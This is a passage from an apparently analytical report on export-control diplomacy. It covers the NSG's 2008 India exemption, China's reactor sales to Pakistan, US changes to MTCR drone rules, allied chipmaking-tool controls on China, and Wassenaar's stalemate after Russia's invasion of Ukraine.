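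India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, helped to win over the last sceptics on 5 September by repeating that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. American diplomats could also point out to them that the group was already negotiating stricter rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports to all countries. One draft rule would have barred these exports to any country outside the NPT, so a separate ban for India seemed less necessary.

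All 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to the exemption on 6 September. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) mentions only an exchange of views and a decision by consensus. But one diplomat told Reuters that the decision was met with complete silence and that many governments felt the Americans had pressured them into it.

### What the sceptics obtained

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 statement on India, published by the IAEA as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, let members sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. Members had to tell one another at each annual meeting which nuclear transfers to India they had approved. The group's existing guidelines, which called for restraint, still applied to exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

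The sceptics did not get an automatic end to trade after a nuclear test. The exemption does not mention future tests directly, although the group's members based it on the commitments that Mukherjee had repeated. The group must meet if one member thinks that circumstances require consultations. It would then need another consensus to stop the trade collectively, and a single supplier with Indian contracts could block that.

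Several governments tried to make up for this with national statements. New Zealand said it expected an Indian test to make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland took similar positions. Ireland also said it understood that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. A diplomat told the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) that these statements were now in the group's internal records, where members could refer to them later. They would strengthen a government's case for stopping its own sales, but they did not oblige France or Russia to stop theirs.

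### Who could sell first

The exemption covered every supplier, so American companies risked losing the first contracts to foreign competitors. France and Russia had already negotiated preliminary agreements with India and expected to sign them within weeks. American companies could not compete until Congress approved the 2007 agreement, and the Hyde Act required Congress to wait 30 days before voting. The administration pressed Congress to move faster. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October.

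Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded a concession in return for a quick vote, and Rice promised that the United States would give its "highest priority" to persuading the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban enrichment and reprocessing exports to countries outside the NPT.

In 2011, after seven years of debate, the group agreed on revised guidelines for these technologies. Indian newspapers and opposition parties called the change a reversal of the 2008 exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. Their complaint was politically understandable because Singh had presented the exemption as the end of India's nuclear isolation. But the exemption had explicitly left these exports under the group's general guidelines, which the members could tighten later. The sceptics had kept that provision in 2008, which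 gave them a later chance to get some of what India had refused them.

### China's further reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and has not signed the NPT. China had built one power reactor for it at Chashma and agreed to build a second before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group accepted the second reactor under a "grandfather clause", which lets a new member complete deals it made before joining. People present when China joined told the Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American think tank, that China had said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors.

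By 2010 China was preparing to supply Pakistan with the Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 reactors. The Chinese government said that a 2003 agreement between the two countries covered them. The US State Department disagreed and told The Washington Times (2010) that if the grandfather clause did not apply, China would need an exception approved by consensus, "as was done for India".

China never obtained such an exception. At the group's 2010 meeting, the United States and other members asked China to explain its plans, but Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports would follow the guidelines. Members could not agree on whether the grandfather clause covered the reactors, so they took no collective action. China and Pakistan were reportedly discussing three more reactors by January 2014, according to NDTV.

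### Did the exemption for India cause the Chinese sales?

The timing gives the claim some support. Pakistan had asked for the two reactors after 2004, but China held back until American, French, Japanese and Russian firms were preparing to sell to India (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Pakistan demanded equal treatment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), China had also told the group that it favoured an exemption for India on the principle of "non-discrimination". This suggests that Chinese officials were already thinking about Pakistan when they let the exemption pass.

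But China was looking for ways to protect its existing and future nuclear sales to Pakistan well before Bush and Singh made their announcement. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, quotes the group's records of talks with China in 2001. The Chinese ambassador, Sha, warned that full-scope safeguards could affect "existing and potential future cooperation" with Pakistan. A year later China asked how the group treated existing contracts.

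The delay after 2004 may also have had a practical cause. Chashma-2 was due for completion in 2011, so by 2010 the Chinese builders had reason to start on the next order. China also defended the sale by citing the 2003 agreement rather than India's exemption. That defence is hard to reconcile with what China reportedly told the group in 2004, but it did not depend on anything the United States had done.

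China would probably have sold Pakistan more reactors even without the exemption for India. The exemption may have brought the sale forward, and it made American objections less convincing, because the United States could no longer argue that suppliers should never sell reactors to a country that had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. It could still complain that China had not asked for permission.

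Although China had accepted the exemption, it blocked India's application to join the group in 2016. The Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* reports that China objected partly on the grounds that India had not signed the NPT, while continuing to defend its own sales to Pakistan.

### What India gave in return

Rice called the exemption a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Much of their disagreement was about the value of India's commitments.

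| What India promised | What members gained | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspection of civilian nuclear facilities | An inspection agreement, in force from 11 May 2009 | India chose the facilities and kept its weapons sector outside |
| An additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers | More access to civilian facilities | Largely symbolic while the weapons sector went uninspected |
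| A continued moratorium on nuclear tests | A political commitment they could cite after a test | India already had this policy, and a test would not automatically end trade |
| Export controls in line with the group's lists and guidelines | A potential supplier outside the group following its rules | Voluntary |
| No transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | Support for the group's own policy | Voluntary |

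The inspections were the most concrete gain. They gave suppliers a way to check that imported reactors and fuel stayed in civilian use, although they did not limit India's weapons programme. Suppliers also had some leverage over India's promise of civilian use, because they could not legally deliver until the inspection agreement was in force.

India's promise to follow international export controls also had some lasting effect. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2016 and is the only country admitted since 2004. A 2022 study of the regime by Brockmann, Bromley and Héau for the research institute SIPRI gives two practical reasons for India's application: India expected easier access to missile technology, and it wanted to strengthen its case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 2008 exemption was not the only reason India joined, but it made good export controls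 more useful to India.

### Why large drones count as missiles

The MTCR's strong presumption against exports applies to Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members should approve these exports only on "rare occasions", whatever the buyer's intended use, and may not export factories for making Category I systems at all. Category II covers less sensitive items, including many components and some smaller drones, and governments have more freedom to approve their sale.

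The founding members chose these thresholds in 1987 to restrict missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. The thresholds also cover the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that armed forces use for surveillance and air strikes and that flies far more slowly than a typical cruise missile. American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers to China, which is outside the regime, because of the rules.

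Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued for change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He said that refusing to sell slow drones did little to stop their spread, because less careful suppliers sold them instead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that experts had worried for decades that a buyer might turn a drone into a cruise missile, but that two RAND studies had played down this risk.

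### From a failed proposal to a national decision

The United States first raised the problem with the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed that they treat some Category I drones as Category II, using maximum speed to separate them from more dangerous systems. The limit would be 800 kilometres per hour, and the change would not apply to cruise missiles. Over the next two years, members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two full annual meetings, and American officials revised it several times in response to comments.

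Many members supported the proposal, according to Ford, but the regime requires unanimity. SIPRI identifies Russia as the main opponent. On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the 800-kilometre-per-hour speed limit to its own exports without the other members' agreement.

Ford insisted that this followed the guidelines. Ford argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The guidelines also leave the final decision on each export to the government concerned. Officials would continue to examine each sale and refuse it if the buyer seemed likely to use the drone for weapons of mass destruction.

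The comparison with a trial is imperfect because a court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant at a time, on evidence about that person, while the United States overcame the presumption against exports for a whole class of drones before it knew who would buy them. Officials still reviewed each sale but no longer presumed they should refuse it. That is hard to reconcile with a guideline that permits such exports only on rare occasions.

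Close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to reinterpret the rules on its own. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center described "great and widespread opposition" among them in *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, a report by the defence trade publication Shephard. Yet SIPRI found that the international response to the announcement was muted, and that most of the public criticism came from members of Congress and American arms control experts. The allies apparently did not want to quarrel publicly over a decision they had failed to prevent.

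The other members' reactions to two American missile decisions in 2021 were also muted. The United States had long limited South Korea's missiles through a bilateral agreement. It relaxed the limits several times between 2012 and 2020 and lifted them entirely in May 2021. Later that year, it decided to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which exceed the Category I thresholds. American officials explained to the other members why they thought both decisions complied with the guidelines, and SIPRI found no member that publicly disagreed.

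### The further changes of 2025 and 2026

President Biden kept the 2020 drone policy and loosened American missile-technology rules again in January 2025, mainly to help close allies. CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* argues that other countries had never applied the guidelines as strictly as the United States did. If so, the changes partly brought American practice closer to that of its partners.

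The Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review exports of large military drones much as it does fighter aircraft, deciding each case under its general policy on arms sales. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe were other likely customers.

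Commercial competition was a central reason for the change. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that an American official told Reuters it would make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Türkiye and China. The State Department nevertheless said the MTCR remained an important part of American security policy.

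The Commerce Department eased its separate controls on many civilian drones through rules in January and August 2026. But both rules withheld new licence exemptions from drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so the 1987 thresholds still mattered even in American regulations.

### Did other members change their own exports?

The White House hoped in 2020 that other members would follow its example, Airforce Technology reported, but there is little public evidence that they did. The Congressional Research Service's list of governments that have exported Category I drones, updated in September 2025, consists of the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Only the United States is a member of the regime, and the Emirates deny exporting such drones.

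That list appears to be incomplete. Türkiye, a member, is one of the world's leading drone exporters. Its best-known model, the TB2, costs about $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for an MQ-9, according to Crisis Group. The TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so it falls outside Category I. But Türkiye also makes the much larger Akıncı, which can carry more than a tonne. In 2023, the Akıncı's manufacturer agreed to sell it to Saudi Arabia.

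The Akıncı sale is the most likely sign that another member became less restrained. But the drone first flew in December 2019, seven months before the American announcement, so Türkiye had already decided to build it. The American change may have made the later export easier to justify, although Türkiye's wish to build up its arms industry explains the sale at least as well.

The clearest reaction to the 2020 change came from Israel, which exports armed drones and is outside the regime. It lobbied Washington not to restore the old restrictions, according to Shephard's *Déjà vu hovers over MTCR but manufacturer fears may prove unfounded*. Israel evidently thought its own sales depended partly on American policy.

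China also revised its drone controls in October 2026, tightening some and easing others. Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that Chinese experts attributed the changes to advances in technology. The three-hour endurance threshold resembles one the United States adopted for civilian drones two months earlier, but the similarity alone does not show that China was responding to the US change.

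Members may have changed their practice in ways that outsiders cannot see, since members exchange information about refusals confidentially. Few members make large drones for export, so most had no sales to approve. The September 2025 changes are too recent for a fair test, because large arms deals usually take years.

### What consent protects

The exemption for India was no more restrictive than the American decision on drones, even though the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group consented to it. It allowed all of them to sell to India, whereas the drone decision changed only American exports. Other countries' commitments on drones stayed the same because Russia refused to amend the guidelines.

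The need for consent gave reluctant governments bargaining power. Despite heavy pressure, the six sceptics helped keep nuclear sales to India within limits that every supplier had accepted. The allies that opposed the drone policy had some influence while the United States still wanted a formal amendment, but they lost most of it once Washington decided to act alone.

Consent also preserves a shared understanding of what the rules allow. After 2008 the State Department could tell China that a sale to Pakistan needed the same approval as sales to India. A member that reinterprets the guidelines on its own cannot make that argument as convincingly. If France decided that another class of missile deserved an exception, it could repeat Ford's reasoning almost word for word. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that even an agreed change for drones might set a precedent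 for relaxing controls on conventionally armed missiles.

But a consensus rule offers little protection against a member that claims the guidelines already permit its sale. China could supply reactors to Pakistan without the other members' approval as long as they disagreed about whether it had broken the rules.

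## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking tools, 2019 to mid-2025

The United States could not keep chipmaking tools from China on its own, although it could loosen its drone controls without its partners' consent. It also could not expect the Wassenaar Arrangement to add the tools to its control list, because Russia would veto the change. It therefore negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, which adopted controls under their own laws.

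### The Dutch decision on EUV, 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, US rules applied to many high-tech goods made abroad only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of their value. A Commerce Department audit reportedly found that ASML's machine fell below that threshold, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale.

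American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019. ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China obtained the machine. The Dutch government did not renew the licence. The US ambassador publicly confirmed the pressure in January 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

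The Netherlands did not need a new law to restrict EUV exports, because the machines were already on the Wassenaar list. The decision also cost ASML fairly little, since the company had not yet shipped an EUV machine to China and expected its Chinese sales of older machines to grow.

The Dutch also had their own security concerns. Allen and Goldston (2025), of the think tank CSIS, quote an October 2020 memo in which the Dutch defence ministry warned that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner. The ministry wrote the memo more than a year after the EUV decision, so it is only indirect evidence of the government's motives in 2019.

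### Washington moves first, October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The threshold for processors was 16 nanometres, an industry label on which lower numbers mean more advanced chips. American companies needed a licence to sell 11 types of specialised tool anywhere in China, or to sell any other tool to a factory there that made advanced chips. Officials applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to give any advanced-chip factory in China any help, even help with foreign equipment.

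The United States moved first both to show its allies that it would share the costs and because Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could, according to CSIS. Moving first put American toolmakers at risk. None of the 11 specialised tools had a foreign substitute, and Dutch and Japanese companies had seen little profit in spending billions to develop one. Without American competitors in China, they could have found it worthwhile, and their new machines might later have won customers from American toolmakers in other markets.

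But allies could not easily see the cost to American companies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. The companies probably lost some sales because of the controls, but they were still selling more than before. They also shipped more of their tools from factories outside the United States, at first partly to stay legally beyond the reach of American controls.

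ASML thought it had already made a sacrifice. In December 2022 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, complained that American companies could sell China their most advanced chips while ASML could sell it only older machines. He was only partly right, because American rules issued that October had stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips. But until October 2023 Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a slightly weaker chip that TSMC made with EUV machines. China could not make such chips itself because the Dutch had refused to let ASML sell it those machines.

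### The understanding of January 2023

The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not settled all the details. They published no text, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to prevent their companies from selling China substitutes for restricted American tools. Because the terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a later sale broke the agreement or fell outside it.

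The United States had also helped the allies' companies in December 2022 by putting Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. The listing made it harder for the company, a potential competitor of ASML and Nikon, to get foreign parts. CSIS thought this had probably helped to win Dutch and Japanese support.

The Wassenaar list gave neither ally a basis for controlling DUV machines. One criterion is light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, but the most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light of exactly 193 nanometres. They print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. The list also has a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print, but it ignores the effect of repeated exposures.

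### The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists the letter's three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The second and third go well beyond the purposes of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The government based the controls on an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

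The rule took effect on 1 September. According to Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023), it covered certain lithography machines and three kinds of equipment for depositing or growing thin films. It also covered related software and technology, and the protective films used in EUV production.

Japan announced its controls at the end of March and brought them into force on 23 July. They covered 23 types of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

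Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China as the target. Japan required licences for all destinations, though the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the procedure is simpler for 42 countries and territories. The American announcement of October 2022 had mentioned China 20 times, and Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* reported that some officials in Tokyo thought this combative approach might make coordination harder.

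China objected despite the neutral wording. Its ambassador to the Netherlands said that China "won't just swallow this". Its foreign minister, Qin Gang, reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once held back Japan's own chip industry. In July China announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

### What the controls left open

The Dutch and Japanese rules controlled a list of machines, while the American rules also controlled who could buy other machines, what buyers could do with them and who could help. The table below shows the main differences in the first years after the understanding.

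| What a government might control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced tools | Licence for all of China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Licence for all destinations outside the EU, decided case by case | Licence for all destinations, reportedly without a presumption of denial |
| Other tools for factories that make advanced chips | Licence required | No general control | No general control |
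| Sales to named Chinese chip companies | Entity List | No public equivalent | Public list limited to companies linked to certain weapons |
| Help from its own citizens and companies | Licence required | Not for chipmaking | Not for chipmaking |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Controlled | No specific control | No specific control |

The most important gap was in older immersion DUV machines, which can make chips at the 7-nanometre level with repeated exposures. According to a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Dutch rule of 2023 stopped Chinese purchases of ASML's newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, because the United States restricted that model only for certain advanced factories.

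Buyers said they wanted the NXT:1980i for factories making less advanced chips, which it can also produce. The committee suspected that buyers might be diverting some machines to advanced production but did not prove it. A country-wide ban would make diversion much harder, but it would also block sales for ordinary chip production, and ASML and the Dutch government had more reason to protect those sales. The gap remained open for years, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) still calls the older immersion machines a critical gap, though it credits allied controls with keeping EUV out of China.

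Rules that apply only to named companies have a similar weakness. The American company Lam Research sold about $900 million less in 2024 than in 2023 to Chinese companies that were already on US restricted lists, but its sales to companies Washington had listed by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The committee thought Lam might have shifted business from listed companies to others doing the same work, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law.

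The allies may have restricted more than they made public. Allen and Goldston found no ally with a public list of restricted Chinese chip companies. The Select Committee, which corresponded privately with both ambassadors, says the Netherlands and Japan restricted some ASML and Tokyo Electron tools for particular users. Both accounts would be true if the governments imposed these restrictions through unpublished licensing decisions.

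Servicing also caused friction. Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance and spare parts, so stopping repairs can gradually reduce the output of machines a factory already owns. American companies could not service tools in advanced Chinese factories without a licence, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still could. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop such work, and that by September the Dutch government was planning some limits. Even the Select Committee, which wanted much stricter rules, accepted that some servicing of lithography machines might help protect controlled technology.

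### Buying before the rules took effect

Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after. ASML also had licences to deliver some restricted machines until the end of 2023. Chinese companies used this time to buy chipmaking tools. China's imports of these tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

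China kept buying chipmaking tools after the rules took effect. It imported about $26 billion worth in the first seven months of 2024, according to Chinese customs data. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three large American toolmakers had combined revenue of $38 billion from China in the 2024 financial year, according to figures the Select Committee collected from them. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide total. China's share of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

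CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese companies bought equipment early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. But these figures include many tools that no country had restricted, and China was using large state subsidies to build factories for older types of chips. It would have imported a lot of equipment anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the $26 billion was spent on stockpiling.

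### Who was taking whose customers?

By 2024 Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were complaining to American officials that US controls hurt them while foreign competitors kept selling. The Select Committee's figures partly support this. The three companies' combined sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Sales to such companies more than tripled at both ASML, to $2.98 billion, and Tokyo Electron, to $1.23 billion.

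These figures overstate backfilling. Most of ASML's revenue comes from lithography machines, which the American companies do not make, so its sales could hardly have replaced theirs. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, so its sales are the better test, but the committee did not show which of those sales had replaced American ones. The lists also include companies that American investors are barred from funding or that the Pentagon has linked to China's military, but neither listing by itself prohibits exports.

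The contrast nearly disappears if the count includes Chinese companies that Washington restricted later. Companies on the lists by February 2025 had provided 20 per cent of 2024 revenue at two of the American toolmakers, and 19 per cent at ASML and Tokyo Electron. Washington also licensed many sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in 2020. Between 2021 and 2024, two unnamed toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 149. The approved licences were very probably not for the most advanced tools, but they weakened the argument that only American companies were making a sacrifice.

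The American toolmakers also feared permanently losing their Chinese customers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unusually broad American controls led Chinese chipmakers to remove American tools from their factories because they no longer trusted the suppliers. Another CSIS analysis found that China had set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign tools. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it. Its effort supports both explanations, since YMTC was following national policy and also feared future American controls.

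### The threat and the exemption of 2024

In the summer of 2024 the Biden administration told its allies that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if the companies kept supplying China with advanced technology. Chinese officials, meanwhile, were threatening Japan with economic retaliation if it restricted sales and servicing further.

On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government expanded its own controls to cover two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States had claimed the power to license their sale to certain advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts, abandoning the 25 per cent threshold that had protected ASML in 2019. Exporters now needed a Dutch licence instead of a US one. Reinette Klever, the new trade minister, said she had acted for security reasons, but the Government of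 the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states that officials would decide case by case and that the measure was not a ban.

ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its business, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024). The change mattered more politically, because the Dutch government regained the power to decide on a Dutch company's exports. European governments had fought for the same principle in the pipeline dispute of 1982, but this time they could settle the matter by adopting their own control.

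On 2 December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of foreign-made chipmaking tools, on the grounds that they contained chips made with American technology. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar country-wide controls. South Korea was not exempt, but Allen and Goldston thought it might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. The exemption rewarded governments for adopting their own controls. It also left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell many tools from their home countries to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply without a licence.

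The two companies' sales to restricted Chinese companies seem to have fallen slightly in early 2025 but were still higher than in 2022. The Select Committee wanted the government to apply the rule to allied tools if diplomacy failed. The MATCH Act of 2026 included the same idea.

### Persuasion, pressure or shared concern?

American pressure explains the timing better than anything else. The Netherlands had licensed an EUV sale before the American campaign began, and neither ally restricted DUV machines until after Washington had acted. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard". The remark is more believable because it was awkward for a government that presented its controls as its own security decisions. Schoof also said that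 the Netherlands and the United States were aligned on China.

In 2019 Washington had to rely largely on persuasion because it had no legal means to block the sale. The intelligence report may have changed Rutte's view of the danger, but it came from the country the Netherlands most depended on for its defence. By 2024 the United States could make a much stronger legal threat, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still did not agree to everything it wanted.

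The Netherlands and Japan both accepted that China should not have the most advanced tools. Their choice of what to restrict suggests that this shared concern was real but limited. The Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security in April 2023, and a former ASML employee who had stolen company secrets reportedly went to work for Huawei. In April 2025, after the exemption was in place, the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list. It may have done so partly to keep the exemption, but the addition also fits its earlier concern with advanced production.

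Neither the Netherlands nor Japan publicly adopted the broader American restrictions on named chip companies and on all help to advanced factories. European law has no equivalent of the Entity List, which partly explains this. But Allen and Goldston point out that both countries used existing legal powers for their 2023 controls, so a lack of authority cannot fully explain why they took so long. The two governments may have been reluctant to lose sales and provoke China, or Washington may have handled the diplomacy badly.

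The American decision to give up sales first mattered more for some tools than for others. The Dutch stopped EUV sales to China three years before the United States imposed its broad controls on American toolmakers, so they evidently did not need that example. But a promise not to replace American sales made sense only once American companies had stopped selling. Fourteen of Japan's 23 controlled items are deposition or etching machines, for which American companies are the main competitors, and much of the Japanese list therefore depended on the American controls.

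## The Wassenaar Arrangement since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Besides chipmaking tools, Russia could use its veto to keep quantum computers, industrial 3D printers and other new products off the Wassenaar list. The United States and its allies wanted to control these products, so each government put the same items on its own national list.

### A regime with a sanctioned member

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both remained members after the invasion of February 2022. Russia was chairing the MTCR at the time. According to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, most members stopped working with the Russian chair, who still made an official visit to Belarus on the regime's behalf about a week after the invasion. Neither the MTCR nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group could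 agree on a public statement that year. Wassenaar avoided this problem because its chair issues the annual statement without needing consensus.

The invasion also gave Russia a new reason to oppose additions to the lists. The United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine relied partly on the regimes' lists to decide which dual-use goods to withhold from Russia. If Russia agreed to list a new product, it might therefore help extend the sanctions against itself. This is only a likely motive, since Wassenaar's discussions are confidential.

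### What passed and what stalled

The members have continued to revise existing entries. In late 2022, at their first plenary since 2019, they agreed on changes to both the munitions and dual-use lists. The United States put these into effect in October 2023 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members made further changes in 2023 and 2024. In its memorandum of 8 September 2025, the European Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes across all the regimes in 2024.

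The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 followed the same pattern. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also dropped controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement mentions no new controls on quantum computers or chipmaking equipment. The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, in the Arrangement's 30th year.

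Official documents contain much less about the proposals that failed. The 2025 statement does not mention any, and the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says only that Russia "is reported to be hampering the adoption of new controls". SIPRI goes further, reporting that several major proposals for new entries have failed since 2022 and that members used Wassenaar to discuss quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). These accounts make the subjects of the dispute fairly clear, but they do not identify the exact proposals or show whether any member besides Russia objected.

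Russia may not be responsible for the whole delay. Allen and Goldston estimate in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, partly because members usually have only one opportunity a year, so a proposal made in 2022 might not have passed until 2025 even without a Russian veto.

### Matching lists and the American exception

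The workaround, which some officials and analysts call "Wassenaar minus one", begins with technical discussions among governments, partly in Wassenaar. Each government then adds the agreed items to its own control list, with the same or similar technical thresholds. Russia cannot veto these controls because there is no formal vote.

On 6 September 2024, the United States added an incentive through a rule that required a licence to export certain items to any country (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The items included quantum computers and their components, some etching machines, additive manufacturing equipment, and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design for the most advanced chips. Officials would presume denial for countries of concern such as China, presume approval for a group of partner countries, and decide case by case for the rest.

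The rule also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country has adopted an equivalent control on an item, companies can send it there without an American licence. An American manufacturer can therefore ship a quantum computer to a laboratory in Italy without applying to Washington. If the laboratory later wants to send the machine to China, it needs permission from both Italy and the United States. The exception saves companies paperwork and delay but opens few new markets, because the United States would probably have approved most sales to these partners anyway.

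The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 14 countries that qualified for the US licence exception, for at least some items, by 2 December 2024. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain qualified on 6 September. Denmark and Finland followed on 17 September, when Japan also qualified for more items. Norway joined on 1 November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December. South Korea, a Wassenaar member with a large chip industry, was not on the list.

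These are the dates of American recognition, and some governments had adopted their controls earlier. The United States was therefore not acting alone, as it had when it restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. But only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item, and the coverage of some products was thin:

| Item | Partners recognised by 2 December 2024 | Which of the 14 were missing |
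|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 | None |
| Certain dry etching machines | 14 | None |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 13 | New Zealand |
| Cooling systems for quantum computers | 6 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Japan, New Zealand, Slovenia, Spain |
| Masks for EUV lithography | 5 | The same eight and Germany |
| Additive manufacturing equipment | 5 | The same eight and Germany |

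Some countries matched only part of an entry. Australia, Denmark, France, Japan and Slovenia, for example, qualified for only one of two types of electronics used in quantum computing. A country missing from an entry may still have controlled the item, but in a way that American officials did not consider equivalent.

### The EU's list of 2025

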